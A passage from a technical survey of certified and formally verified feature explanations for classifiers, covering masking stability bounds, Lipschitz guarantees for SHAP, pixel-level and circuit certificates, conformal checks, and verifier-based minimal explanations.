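where 1_T(α) is 1 if the mask shows every feature in T and 0 otherwise. The weight w(T) is the extra effect of having the whole group visible, beyond the effects of the smaller groups inside it. The weights follow from the smallest group upwards: w(∅) is the output when everything is hidden, and

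w(T) = h(T) − Σ_{S ⊊ T} w(S)

where h(T) is the output when only T is visible.

The simplest combination is AND, which outputs 1 when features 1 and 2 are both visible and 0 otherwise. Its only non-zero weight is w({1, 2}) = 1. The jagged classifier has a weight of 0.1 for the empty group, 0.7 for feature 1, 0 for feature 2 and −0.5 for features 1 and 2 together. When both features are visible, it outputs 0.1 + 0.7 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.3.

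Independent random masking multiplies the joint effect of t features by λᵗ, so smoothing replaces each weight w(T) with

λ^|T| × w(T)

At λ = 0.8, the weight of AND falls from 1 to 0.64. A single feature keeps 80% of its effect, while the joint effect of ten features keeps 11%, so mild smoothing largely preserves simple effects and removes most of those that depend on many features at once.

The usual tool in this field is the Fourier expansion, which uses functions that equal 1 or −1 depending on whether an even or odd number of features in a group are visible. In that form, AND needs four terms:

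¼ − ¼χ₁ − ¼χ₂ + ¼χ₁₂

Random masking also moves weight from each group of features to the smaller groups inside it, which makes its effect hard to follow. The Fourier functions treat hiding and revealing a feature symmetrically, but random masking only hides features, and incremental stability concerns only revealing them.

A variant of the Fourier expansion shows that, at λ = 0.8, the smoothed classifier's variance over random masks that show 62.5% of the features on average is at most 60% of the original classifier's variance over masks that show half. The original classifier receives half of the features in both cases, since 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Smoothing therefore makes the outputs less variable overall, but this bound doesn't determine how often a particular explanation keeps its class.

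### The bound on the stability rate

Jin and colleagues use the weights w(T) for that. Let γ be the decision margin, the distance between the class probability for the selected features and the boundary at which the class changes. Revealing more features can change the class only if it changes the probability by more than γ.

Now suppose that the average change over all masks within radius r is at most Q. By Markov's inequality, the share of masks with a change above γ is at most Q/γ, and therefore

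τ_r ≥ 1 − Q/γ

Jin and colleagues obtain Q by multiplying the size of each relevant weight by the probability that a random mask completes the group, and adding up the results. Smoothing multiplies each weight by λ or less, so if γ stays the same, the smoothed classifier satisfies

τ_r ≥ 1 − λQ/γ

The gap between the guaranteed rate and 1 thus shrinks by a factor of λ.

The bound can be loose. Suppose each of 147 unselected patches lowers the probability by 0.01, independently of the others, and γ is 0.3. A random mask at radius 3 adds 2.98 patches on average, so Q is 0.030 and the guaranteed stability rate is 90%. Smoothing at λ = 0.8 raises the guarantee to 92%. But three patches can lower the probability by at most 0.03, so the actual rate is 100% with or without smoothing.

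### A gap in the proof

The proof in the preprint, like the one in the early draft by Jin and colleagues, includes in Q only the groups made up entirely of added features. It omits groups that contain both selected and added features, but these also become complete when the added features appear, and their weights then change the output.

The AND function shows the problem. Suppose the selection is feature 1 and the class boundary is 0.5. Adding feature 2 changes the output from 0 to 1 because it completes the group {1, 2}. The proof leaves out that group because feature 1 was already visible, and includes only the group {2}, whose weight is 0. Q is then 0 and the guaranteed stability rate is 100%, but the actual rate is 50%, because one of the two masks within radius 1 changes the class. The same problem occurs with the jagged classifier, where the proof would assign feature 2 an effect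 of 0 even though adding it to feature 1 lowers the probability by 0.5 and flips the prediction.

Counting every group that can become complete repairs the result:

Q = Σ_{T: 1 ≤ |T∖φ(x)| ≤ r} |w(T)| × Pr[α shows all of T]

Here |T∖φ(x)| is the number of features in the group T that the explanation did not select. The factor λ remains because every group in the sum has at least one member, so smoothing multiplies its weight by λ^|T|, which is at most λ. The groups missing from the proof each contain at least one selected feature and one added feature, so their multiplier is at most λ².

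For AND, the corrected Q and γ are both ½, so without smoothing the bound guarantees nothing. At λ = 0.8, the weight of 0.64 reduces Q to 0.32, and the bound guarantees a rate of at least 36%. The actual rate is still 50%, because adding feature 2 now raises the output to 0.64, above the boundary.

The repair makes Q much larger and even harder to compute. The original statement involved only groups of up to r features, while the corrected sum includes groups of up to k + r. With 49 selected patches, each group of added patches can combine with any of the 2⁴⁹ (about 560 trillion) subsets of the selected ones. For a real image classifier, the theorem therefore describes a tendency but cannot provide a usable number. SCA's own guarantee does not depend on this theorem.

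### When smoothing makes an explanation less stable

The theorem also assumes that the margin γ stays fixed, but smoothing changes the output for the selected features too. If the prediction depends on a combination of selected features, the margin can shrink faster than the effects of the added features.

Suppose that the probability of class A is

h = 0.2 + 0.6 × [1 and 2 visible] − 0.2 × [3 visible]

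and that the explanation selects features 1 and 2. Their probability of A is 0.8, and adding feature 3 lowers it to 0.6, so the explanation is stable. With smoothing at λ = 0.8, the effect of the pair shrinks to 0.384 and that of feature 3 to 0.16. The selected features now give A a probability of 0.584, and adding feature 3 lowers it to 0.424, which flips the class. The margin fell by 72%, from 0.3 to 0.084, while feature 3 lost only 20% of its effect.

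Smoothing can lower the actual stability rate even when the margin is unchanged. Suppose a classifier gives A a probability of 0.95 when only feature 2 is visible and 0.45 for every other mask. If the explanation selects feature 1, the classifier predicts B, and adding feature 2 does not change the prediction. After smoothing at λ = 0.8, feature 1 alone still gives A a probability of 0.45. But when feature 2 is added, 16% of the random copies show feature 2 without feature 1, which raises the average to 0.53 and changes the prediction to A. The stability rate at radius 1 therefore drops from 100% to 50%.

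Jin and colleagues present their theorem as improving a lower bound, which is consistent with both examples. Finding out whether mild smoothing raises the actual rate requires measuring the rate for each classifier before and after smoothing, which SCA can do with 150 samples per explanation each time.

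## Guarantees on the explanation itself when the input or the data change

A certificate of stability under masking covers only one fixed explanation. If a photograph becomes slightly brighter, LIME or SHAP may select different patches, and the certificate does not limit how different the new ones can be. Searching for inputs whose explanations change sharply can find bad cases but cannot rule them out. Lin and colleagues proved a bound that rules out such cases for any model that is L-Lipschitz in the input.

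### How smoothness passes from the model to the scores

The first step of the proof bounds how much v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are visible, can differ between two nearby inputs x and x′. If the hidden features are filled with a fixed value or with values from randomly chosen training rows, both inputs get the same fillers. The filled-in copies are then no further apart than x and x′, so their outputs differ by at most L‖x − x′‖₂. The same bound holds after averaging over many fillers.

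Conditional fillers match the visible features, so they change with the input. When a loan applicant's income rises slightly, her hidden age is replaced with ages from a slightly different group of similar customers. The Lipschitz constant of v(S) is then L + 2BM. B is the largest absolute value of the model's output, which is 1 for probabilities. M limits how fast the fillers change, in that the total variation distance between the filler distributions for x and x′ must be at most M times the distance between the visible values. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event.

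M is 0 if the features are independent. For two standardised, normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives an M of 1.5 at a correlation of 0.9, 5.0 at 0.99 and infinity at 1. Conditional fillers therefore offer the best protection against a dishonest model but the weakest guarantee against changes in the input. (For probabilities, the extra term is twice as large as it needs to be. Subtracting ½ from every output halves B without affecting how far any score moves.)

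The second step uses the fact that each score is a weighted sum of the outputs v(S). In the Shapley formula, the positive weights for each feature add up to 1 and the negative ones to −1. If no output changes by more than some amount, no score changes by more than twice that amount. Combining n scores into one straight-line distance adds a factor of √n. For fixed or random fillers, SHAP's scores therefore satisfy

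‖s(x) − s(x′)‖₂ ≤ 2√n × L × ‖x − x′‖₂

For conditional fillers, L + 2BM replaces L. Other methods change only the first factor.

| Method | Score of a feature | Factor | Factor for n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Average change in output when the feature appears, over all orders | 2√n | 16 |
| Occlusion | Drop in output when only this feature disappears | 2√n | 16 |
| RISE | Average output over all masks that show the feature | √n | 8 |

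RISE's smaller factor does not make its ranking more stable. If RISE also subtracted the average output without the feature, both the factor and the gaps between the scores would double.

LIME has no entry because its weights depend on its settings, and Lin and colleagues found no simple formula for them. They computed the weights numerically for 10 to 25 features. With default settings, LIME came close to the Banzhaf value, which averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features with equal weight. The Banzhaf value has the same factor as SHAP. The calculation assumes that LIME fits every mask and doesn't penalize large coefficients, but in practice LIME fits only a sample of masks.

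For images, the bound also requires both inputs to have the same superpixels, and a slight change in colour can shift superpixel boundaries. LIME's default filler depends on the image too, but it causes no such problem because replacing pixels with their average never moves two images further apart.

### What the bound means for a ranking

Lin and colleagues bound the distance between two lists of scores, which says little about their order. A bound on the order follows from the Shapley formula, because the gap between two scores simplifies to

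sᵢ − sⱼ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i,j}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) ]

The weights in the first bracket add up to 1. Moving the input by a distance δ changes each output by at most Lδ, so the gap changes by at most 2Lδ. Feature i is therefore certain to stay ahead of feature j if

δ < (sᵢ − sⱼ) / (2L)

Suppose L is 0.01, and the patches ranked 16th and 17th score 0.031 and 0.030. Their order is guaranteed for input changes smaller than 0.05. Changing each of a photograph's 150,528 numbers by 0.00013 reaches this limit, and a single brightness level is about 0.004. A gap of 0.1 between the scores would allow a change of about three brightness levels in every number. With L = 1, both limits would be a hundred times smaller. The bound can therefore guarantee the rank of a clearly leading patch on a very smooth model, but it can hardly ever guarantee exactly which patches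 are in the top quarter.

These results assume exact values of v(S). When the fillers are a random sample, the bound needs an extra term for rerun noise, and this term does not shrink as x′ approaches x. If the model outputs probabilities, the inequality that Lin and colleagues use for this term requires about 18,400 filler rows, instead of the usual 100, to get one masked output within 0.01 of its true value with 95% confidence.

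### Smoother models and steadier scores

Lin and colleagues checked the bound on a logistic regression with four features, for which they could calculate L. The observed changes in the scores stayed below the bound, and the largest changes grew in proportion to L when they rescaled the model's coefficients. The bound was often loose. When two features were identical, it was infinite for conditional fillers, although the scores were much more stable than an infinite bound would suggest.

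For neural networks, they varied weight decay, a training penalty on large weights that lowers an upper limit on L. They trained networks on wine ratings, handwritten digits and two sets of colour photographs, then added random noise to the inputs. The Shapley scores changed less when they used more weight decay. On the wine data, which has 11 features, they could evaluate all 2,048 masks, and the pattern held for all three kinds of filler.

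Weight decay can also flatten a model's outputs, which would shrink all its scores and hence the distances between them. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared the scores by correlation, which ignores their overall size, and found similar results on the wine data and the digits. Accuracy barely changed on three of the four datasets, but strong weight decay could lower it for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs. The experiments support the direction of the theorem but do not certify any of the networks, because nobody calculated a usable L for them.

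Stable scores can also be consistently wrong. A model that ignores its input has an L of 0, and its scores never change. The regression model for which SHAP attributed all the importance to an irrelevant feature was also Lipschitz, so the bound applies to its misleading scores just as it does to accurate ones.

An explainer can even be stable because its output barely depends on the model. Lin and colleagues tested for this by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer. On the wine data, the scores from methods that hide features ended up almost uncorrelated with the original scores, as they should. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation stayed at around 0.5 even after all the learned parameters had been replaced.

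### When the model is smooth only most of the time

A global constant L has to cover every pair of inputs, including pairs that never occur in practice. In *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, Khan, Masoomi and colleagues require only that two randomly drawn nearby inputs satisfy the Lipschitz condition with probability at least 1 − α. If hidden features are set to zero, SHAP's scores for such a pair then have a probability of at least 1 − β of satisfying the bound with the factor 2√n.

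The failure rate β for the scores can be larger than α, because the masked copies must satisfy the condition as well as the original inputs. It approaches 0 as α does. Allowing exceptions makes the condition more realistic for a trained network, which may be smooth around most customers and change abruptly around a few. But the guarantee applies to random pairs, so a particular customer cannot use it to determine whether her explanation is one of the exceptions. It also offers little protection against someone who deliberately looks for exceptions.

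### Certifying an explanation pixel by pixel

Proving a useful Lipschitz constant for a large network is difficult. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid the problem by smoothing the explanation and leaving the classifier alone:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the image and compute the attribution scores. Repeat this for 100 noisy copies.
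2. For each copy, label the top K% of pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel as important if the probability of that label exceeds a threshold τ, and as unimportant if the probability of the other label does. Otherwise, leave the pixel undecided.

This turns the explanation into a separate yes-or-no classification of every pixel, so the theorem for smoothed classifiers applies. It covers every change to the image within a straight-line distance of

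R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. The default settings are σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give a radius of 0.10. Because 100 copies give only an estimate of each probability, a pixel needs the same label in well over 75 of them. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues state that a certified pixel keeps its verdict everywhere within the radius, but the formula guarantees slightly less. Suppose a pixel has an 80% probability of being important. At the edge of the radius, that probability can fall to about 57%, which is still a majority but no longer above the threshold. Repeating the procedure on the altered image could therefore leave the pixel undecided, but could not correctly certify the pixel as unimportant.

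A radius of 0.10 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, it allows a change of one level in about 650 of the photograph's 150,528 numbers, or 25 levels in one number. Revealing a mid-grey patch moves the image about 240 times as far as this radius, so these certificates do not cover masking.

Anani and colleagues applied the procedure to 12 attribution methods and five ImageNet classifiers (three ResNets, a VGG network and a Vision Transformer), using 100 photographs that two of the classifiers recognised with high confidence. They did not test LIME or SHAP. Two of the 12 methods, RISE and occlusion, hide parts of the image. Five work backwards through the network from its output, and five use the activations of its internal layers.

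When the methods scored the image's pixels directly, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels on ResNet-18 at every radius tested. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output backwards through the network, came second. The other four methods that work backwards through the network had almost no certified pixels. Larger radii generally reduced the share because they came with more noise. Most methods did better when they scored the network's coarse final layer and enlarged the result to the size of the image.

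The share of certified pixels does not measure whether the explanation is correct. An explainer that always selects the top left corner would have 100% of its pixels certified. Similarly, in the experiments, plain gradients and their variant guided backpropagation were among the most stable methods at the final layer of ResNet-18 because they produced nearly the same grid pattern whatever the noise.

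Anani and colleagues exposed the problem by placing four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measuring how many of the certified important pixels fell on the photograph of the class being explained. The two gradient methods did about as well as random selection. RISE, LRP and occlusion were nearly perfect when K was 10%. Deleting the certified pixels, a common alternative test, would have been misleading because it sharply reduced the classifier's confidence for the two gradient methods. This probably happened because deleting a grid of pixels disrupts the image wherever the grid falls.

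The share of certified pixels includes those certified as unimportant. With K at 5%, a map could have 95% of its pixels certified, none of them as important.

Unlike Multiplicative Smoothing, this method leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so a hospital could use it without replacing its classifier. But the certified map summarises how the classifier behaves on noisy images, and may differ from the map the original method gives for the clean image. The guarantee holds even if the predicted class changes within the radius, so Kiourti and colleagues' objection to demanding steady explanations applies here too.

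The procedure works with any attribution method, including SHAP. For 64 patches, 100 runs of Kernel SHAP would take 217,600 model evaluations per photograph. SHAP's own sampling noise would add to the disagreement between copies and leave more patches undecided.

### A conformal certificate under stress

A bank may care more about the changes it usually sees in applications than about the worst possible change. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* proposes a certificate that suits this case. It uses conformal prediction, which turns measurements on held-out examples into a limit that holds for a new example with a chosen probability.

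The method divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input at a sample of points near each held-out example. With 99 held-out applications, for instance, the ratio for a new application has at least a 90% probability of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the held-out ratios. The method works for any model and does not require a Lipschitz constant.

However, this guarantee is weaker than one that holds for every input in a ball. One application in ten may exceed the limit, and the ratio covers only the sampled neighbours, so an unsampled neighbour may have a worse ratio. The new application must also be exchangeable with the held-out ones, which roughly means that it comes from the same population. Reweighting the examples can correct for a limited shift. For larger shifts, no certificate is available and the proposed system returns no answer.

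The paper cites a figure as a test of this certificate on a deep network, but the figure shows how scarce and mislabelled training data affect prediction errors. The experiments use a simpler measure, 1 minus the cosine similarity between the model's overall pattern of attributions and a reference pattern, with a limit of 0.20.

In the main experiment, a logistic regression predicted which Telegram messages people would forward most. Reducing the training set from 4,000 messages to 300 raised the explanation measure from 0.13 to 0.33. A conformal check on the predictions did not reveal this problem, because its label sets still contained the true label for 91% of messages. Conversely, for a model trained on 2,400 messages from January, the share of label sets containing the true label had fallen to 82% by May, but the explanation measure stayed at 0.18.

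The researchers take this as evidence that predictions and explanations need separate certificates. The first result supports this conclusion, but the second is true by construction. The measure depends on the trained model and not on the messages the model later receives, so it could not have responded to the change between January and May.

In another experiment, an attacker planted a rare phrase in the training messages so that adding it to any message would make the model predict heavy forwarding. The strongest version worked on 88% of messages, while accuracy on matching test data rose from 73% to 89%. The explanation measure was the only indicator that moved in the direction of a warning, rising from 0.10 to 0.18. This was still within the limit of 0.20, so the certificate would have passed the manipulated model.

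### Changes to the data

An explanation also depends on data other than the input, including the model's training examples. Lin and colleagues' second theorem covers changes to these examples indirectly, by comparing the outputs of two models. If the outputs differ by at most ε on every input, the models' SHAP scores for the same input are at most 2√n × ε apart in straight-line distance, and no single score differs by more than 2ε. With conditional fillers, the outputs need to be this close only on realistic inputs. The theorem is useful for a compressed copy of a model, which should give almost the same outputs, but nothing ensures that ε is small after retraining on edited data.

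A simpler guarantee applies when SHAP's background rows change, and it follows from the linearity of Shapley values. An exact SHAP score is the average of the scores computed with each background row separately, and each of those lies between −1 and 1. Replacing one of m rows therefore changes a score by at most 2/m, and the same limit applies to the gap between two scores. The limit is 0.02 with 100 rows and 0.00125 with 1,600 rows. Many of the gaps that determine a top-three list are smaller than 0.02.

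For explanations of a network's internal workings, *Certified Circuits* turns the repeated deletion of random examples into a guarantee against edits to a dataset. A circuit is a small part of a network that is sufficient for one behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles, and replacing a few of the photographs that researchers use to find it can change which neurons it contains. Anani and colleagues delete each example with probability p, repeat the search 1,000 times and certify a neuron as part of the circuit if its probability of inclusion exceeds a threshold τ. The certificate covers up to

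r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example.

The formula follows from the same reasoning as smoothing with random masks. A share pʳ of the copies contains none of the r edited examples, so the edits cannot affect those copies. A neuron's probability of inclusion can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ, and it stays above one half if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half. For images, the default settings of p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95 give a radius of one edit. As with the pixels, a certified neuron can become undecided, because replacing one photograph could lower its probability of inclusion from just above 95% to just above 55%. With larger datasets, a larger share of the examples can be deleted from each copy, which allows a larger radius. Anani and colleagues report radii of up to 59.

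The certified circuits were also smaller. In a ResNet-101 on ImageNet, they reached their best accuracy with 34% of the components, compared with 70% for the ordinary method. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they matched the ordinary circuits' perfect accuracy on three tasks with 38 to 75% fewer connections.

The accuracy figures for images are harder to interpret. With everything outside the circuit switched off, the certified circuits classified 95% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On a collection of especially difficult photographs, the circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. Because the test for each class contains only photographs of that class, a circuit that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100% for crocodiles. The certificate cannot rule this out, because it shows that the choice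 of neurons stays the same when the examples are edited, and a bias shared by all the examples could remain after the edit.

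## Exact verification of explanations

Sampling masks can miss a rare failure, and smoothing a classifier changes the model being explained. Researchers in *formal explainability*, among them João Marques-Silva, Alexey Ignatiev, Guy Katz, Shahaf Bassan and Clark Barrett, try to avoid both problems by proving that, for the original model and a particular input, fixing the selected features forces the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Marques-Silva's criticism of SHAP scores starts from the same idea.

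### Sufficient and minimal explanations

Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call a set of features S a *sufficient* explanation if

f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every permitted z

Here f gives the predicted class, and the input on the left takes the features in S from x and the rest from z. Other papers call the same thing an *abductive* explanation.

The set of all features is always sufficient, so researchers also want the explanation to be small. A sufficient explanation is *subset-minimal* if removing any of its features makes it insufficient, and *cardinally minimal* if no sufficient explanation has fewer features. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which feature 1 is sufficient alone, while features 2 and 3 are sufficient only together. The pair is subset-minimal but not cardinally minimal, because feature 1 alone is a smaller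 sufficient explanation.

What the proof means depends on what the free features may do. There are three common choices:

- **All possible values.** A free pixel can have any brightness, and a free income can be any amount.
- **A small ball around the input.** Each free feature can move by at most ε, for example 5% of the brightness scale.
- **Shown or filler.** Each free feature has either its own value or its filler value. An explanation that is sufficient for this range has full stability under masking.

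A proof that holds for all possible values also covers masking with any filler, from black patches to inpainted ones. A proof that holds only within a small ball around the input generally does not cover masking, because replacing a white pixel with a black one changes its value by the full brightness range.

With 16 of 64 patches selected, there are 2⁴⁸ masks to check, which would take about 900 years at 10,000 model runs per second. The other two ranges contain infinitely many inputs if the features are continuous. Formal methods therefore use a *verifier*, a program that analyzes the whole range at once. It proves that the class never changes, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer.

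A verifier could also handle masks. Blacking out a patch multiplies its pixels by zero, so one extra linear layer can turn a mask into a masked image. The verifier then lets the 48 free entries of the mask take any value between 0 and 1, and a proof for that range covers all 2⁴⁸ masks. But a counterexample with partly visible patches would not refute stability, so an exact answer requires a solver that can restrict the entries to 0 and 1.

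### How hard the problem is

Checking even one selection can be hard, because finding a counterexample is NP-complete for networks built from ReLUs (units that replace negative values with zero). The running time of every known exact method can therefore grow exponentially with the size of such a network.

Finding the smallest sufficient explanation is harder still. It requires finding the smallest set of features that preserves the class for all permitted values of the others, and checking each candidate set is itself a hard problem. Barceló and colleagues showed in 2020 that this task is NP-hard for decision trees and Σ₂ᵖ-hard for neural networks, as Bassan, Huang and Katz recount. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that the result for neural networks means that, under standard assumptions, the number of verifier queries must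 grow exponentially in the worst case, even though each query solves an NP-complete problem.

Probabilistic explanations require only that the predicted class stays the same with probability at least δ when the free features take random values. This condition is easier to meet, but finding a minimal explanation becomes harder. Wäldchen and colleagues proved in 2021 that finding one is NP^PP-hard for classifiers in the form of logical formulas, meaning it combines a hard search with a hard counting problem. In 2022 Arenas and colleagues proved that finding even a subset-minimal probabilistic explanation is NP-hard for decision trees, whereas the strict version takes polynomial time.

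Selecting another feature can lower the probability, though it never weakens a strict guarantee. In the jagged three-feature classifier, 75% of the masks that show feature 1 give class A. Adding feature 2 to the explanation lowers the rate to 50%, because only one of the two masks that show both features gives class A.

### Models that are easy to check

For a decision tree, a program can check whether any permitted input reaches each leaf. The explanation is sufficient if all the reachable leaves give the same class. A tree with 200 leaves needs 200 checks, even if there are trillions of masks.

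Explanations of a *monotone* classifier are even easier to verify. Suppose a bank's model never becomes less favourable when income rises or debt falls, and it has approved a loan. The analyst sets every free feature to its least favourable value and runs the model once. If the model still approves the loan, no other values of those features can change the decision. So if the fillers are these least favourable values, any consistent explanation of an approval is also fully stable. But finding the smallest explanation is still difficult for monotone neural networks, according to *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026).

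Bassan, Elboher and colleagues study networks that add up the outputs of separate small networks, one per feature. A verifier can calculate how far each feature alone can lower the score. Suppose the prediction has a margin of 0.95 and the four largest possible drops are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The first three features can vary together, because their drops total only 0.8, so the explanation needs only the fourth. A program that let the fourth feature vary first could not let any other feature vary, and would return the other three as the explanation.

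After sorting the features in this way, their algorithm finds the smallest explanation with a number of queries that grows logarithmically with the number of features. On a breast cancer dataset, it selected 4.0 features on average in 36 seconds, while the usual one-at-a-time method selected over 16 in more than ten minutes. On a set of home-loan applications, it took longer than the usual method but again selected fewer features, 5.6 compared with 9.5 or 15.6 depending on the order.

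These networks cannot represent combinations such as "not" and "dull". Refaeli and colleagues proved that allowing interactions among even a small, fixed number of features makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-hard again. Exact solutions remain practical if the interactions overlap little. Otherwise, their method requires a stronger guarantee, which must hold even when a feature that occurs in two terms takes a different value in each.

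For example, a free feature might contribute −2 and 3 to two terms at one value, and 3 and −2 at the other. The total is always 1, but the stronger test adds the worst case for each term, gets −4, and rejects the explanation. Explanations that pass are always sufficient, but may contain more features than necessary.

### Freeing one feature at a time

For general networks, most methods settle for a subset-minimal explanation, which takes one query per feature. Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, proceed as follows:

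1. Rank the features by how much the model's confidence changes when each one is altered alone, and start with the least influential.
2. Let the next feature vary, together with all features freed so far, and fix the rest.
3. Ask the verifier for a counterexample, an input in this range with a different class.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, leave the feature free. Otherwise, add it to the explanation.
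5. Repeat from step 2 until every feature has had its turn.

For masks of the jagged classifier, the procedure tests whether each feature can be freed, in the order 1, 2, 3. Feature 1 must stay, because features 2 and 3 alone give class B. Feature 2 can be freed, because features 1 and 3 give class A with or without it. Feature 3 must stay, because freeing it as well would allow the mask that shows only features 1 and 2, which gives B. The resulting explanation, features 1 and 3, is fully stable, whereas SHAP's top feature alone was unstable.

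The program has to retest after each step. If a loan requires either conditions 1 and 2 or conditions 3 and 4, and the applicant meets all four, then it is safe to free condition 1 or condition 3, but not both. The order in which the program frees conditions also determines which pair remains.

If the verifier cannot resolve a query, the feature is included in the explanation. The explanation is still sufficient but may not be minimal. When the verifier finds a counterexample, the user gets a concrete input that shows why the feature matters.

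Wu and colleagues tested VeriX on MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels each) and GTSRB (German traffic signs, scaled to 1,024 pixels). With ε at 5%, the average digit explanation had 181 pixels and took 175 seconds. With ε at 0.5%, the average traffic sign explanation had 357 pixels and took 854 seconds. Checking the pixels in random order increased the average digit explanation to 294 pixels. A faster verifier that more often fails to reach an answer took 106 seconds but selected 331 pixels.

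### Faster methods and larger networks

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the queries by shrinking the network. The program merges neurons that behave alike and calculates a range that must contain the original network's output. If the predicted class scores highest throughout that range, the explanation is also sufficient for the original network. If not, the program splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. Given enough time, it reaches the same explanation as the ordinary method.

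*FAME* instead frees many pixels at once. Its verifier calculates a linear upper bound on how far each other class's score can rise above the predicted class's score, and each freed pixel adds a fixed worst-case amount to that bound. If another class's score is 1.2 lower and three pixels would add 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6, the program can free any two of them but not all three, which would add 1.3. It then recalculates the bounds and looks for more pixels to free.

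FaVeX, the algorithm in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), reuses work between queries. It starts each search for a counterexample from the point that came closest to being one in the previous query, and it reuses the verifier's earlier division of the problem into cases.

The table compares each method with an earlier algorithm. Times are per image, and the rows for different methods are not comparable because the networks, values of ε and computers differ.

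| Method | Images and network | Pixels selected, before and after | Seconds, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | MNIST | same explanation | 208 → 122 |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | same explanation | 1,838 → 1,181 |
| *Explaining, Fast and Slow* | GTSRB | same explanation | 23,504 → 10,235 |
| *FAME* | MNIST, fully connected | 280 → 225 | 13.9 → 8.8 |
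| *FAME* | MNIST, convolutional | 160 → 122 | 56.7 → 5.6 |
| *FAME* | GTSRB, fully connected | 313 → 333 | 56.2 → 5.3 |
| *FAME* | GTSRB, convolutional | 338 → 322 | 185.0 → 7.4 |
| FaVeX | MNIST, 20 ReLUs | 71 → 71 | 65.2 → 21.2 |
| FaVeX | GTSRB, 20 ReLUs | 352 → 352 | 345.5 → 26.1 |
| FaVeX | CIFAR-10, 100 ReLUs | 204 → 204 | 197.6 → 13.9 |

*FAME*'s explanations were larger on the fully connected traffic-sign network, although Boumazouza and colleagues describe them as consistently smaller. The explanations are also minimal only relative to the bounds. On the convolutional MNIST network, a final pass with an exact verifier cut the explanation from 122 pixels to 114 and raised the total time to 34 seconds. Boumazouza and colleagues produced what they believe are the first formal explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

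According to De Palma and colleagues, provably subset-minimal explanations have so far been feasible only for networks with about 20 to 60 ReLUs. They tested the standard method on a convolutional network with 230,000 ReLUs and 17 million parameters. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, it took four hours per MNIST image and seven hours per CIFAR-10 image. It found no counterexamples, so every pixel in these explanations was included because the verifier timed out.

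De Palma and colleagues therefore label such pixels "unknown" and let them vary in later queries, which makes counterexamples easier to find. The MNIST explanations then took 74 minutes and averaged 457 pixels, of which 207 had a counterexample. The CIFAR-10 explanations took 109 minutes and averaged 733 of 1,024 pixels, of which 467 had a counterexample. Each average covers only three images.

They treat the pixels with counterexamples as more important. But the unknown pixels also vary in those counterexamples, and could be what changes the class. This happened in their small example, where a feature that the standard method had proved safe to free gained a counterexample.

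### The case for requiring proofs

Wu and colleagues consider it inappropriate to use explanations without formal guarantees in high-risk settings. They describe a skin-disease model whose explanation mentions only the patient's lesions. If patients with similar lesions but different skin tones get different diagnoses, the explanation is wrong and hides a bias. A proof of sufficiency would rule this out if skin tone is among the features and the permitted range includes other skin tones.

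Anchors, a later method by LIME's creators, uses sampling to look for features that almost guarantee the prediction. When *Explaining, Fast and Slow* checked Anchors explanations with a verifier, only 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on GTSRB and 3% on CIFAR-10. The test is harsh because a single counterexample counts as a failure, while Anchors aims only for a high probability. The results show that most of these explanations don't strictly guarantee the prediction, but not how often they would mislead someone.

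The comparison is fairer for the additive networks, because the sampled version was meant to give the same strict guarantee. Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The explanations took seconds instead of minutes, but only 31% were sufficient on a credit dataset and 25% on the home-loan data, because the samples missed narrow dips in the networks' outputs.

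### Objections and replies

Scale is the most obvious problem. The network that took over an hour per image is small by current standards and had been specially trained to be easier to verify. Faster hardware and better verifiers will help, but reusing proofs gives a limited speedup. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) studied proofs that hold when any few pixels change arbitrarily, which also require a separate check for many combinations of pixels. Their improved method of reusing proofs was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the previous one.

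For small tables, running the model on every relevant mask gives exact answers without a verifier. If an explanation selects four of 16 features, there are 4,096 masks to check. With a fixed filler, this takes 4,096 runs of the original model, compared with the 208,000 that Kernel SHAP makes by default with 100 background rows. Running all 65,536 masks would also identify the smallest fully stable explanation.

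Another common complaint is that explanations are too large. A reader learns little from an explanation that contains 733 of 1,024 pixels, although the size may reflect how the classifier works. VeriX's explanation of a handwritten "2" includes black background pixels because making them white could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) addresses this by replacing pixels with concepts, which are easier to interpret and which a program can keep or erase.

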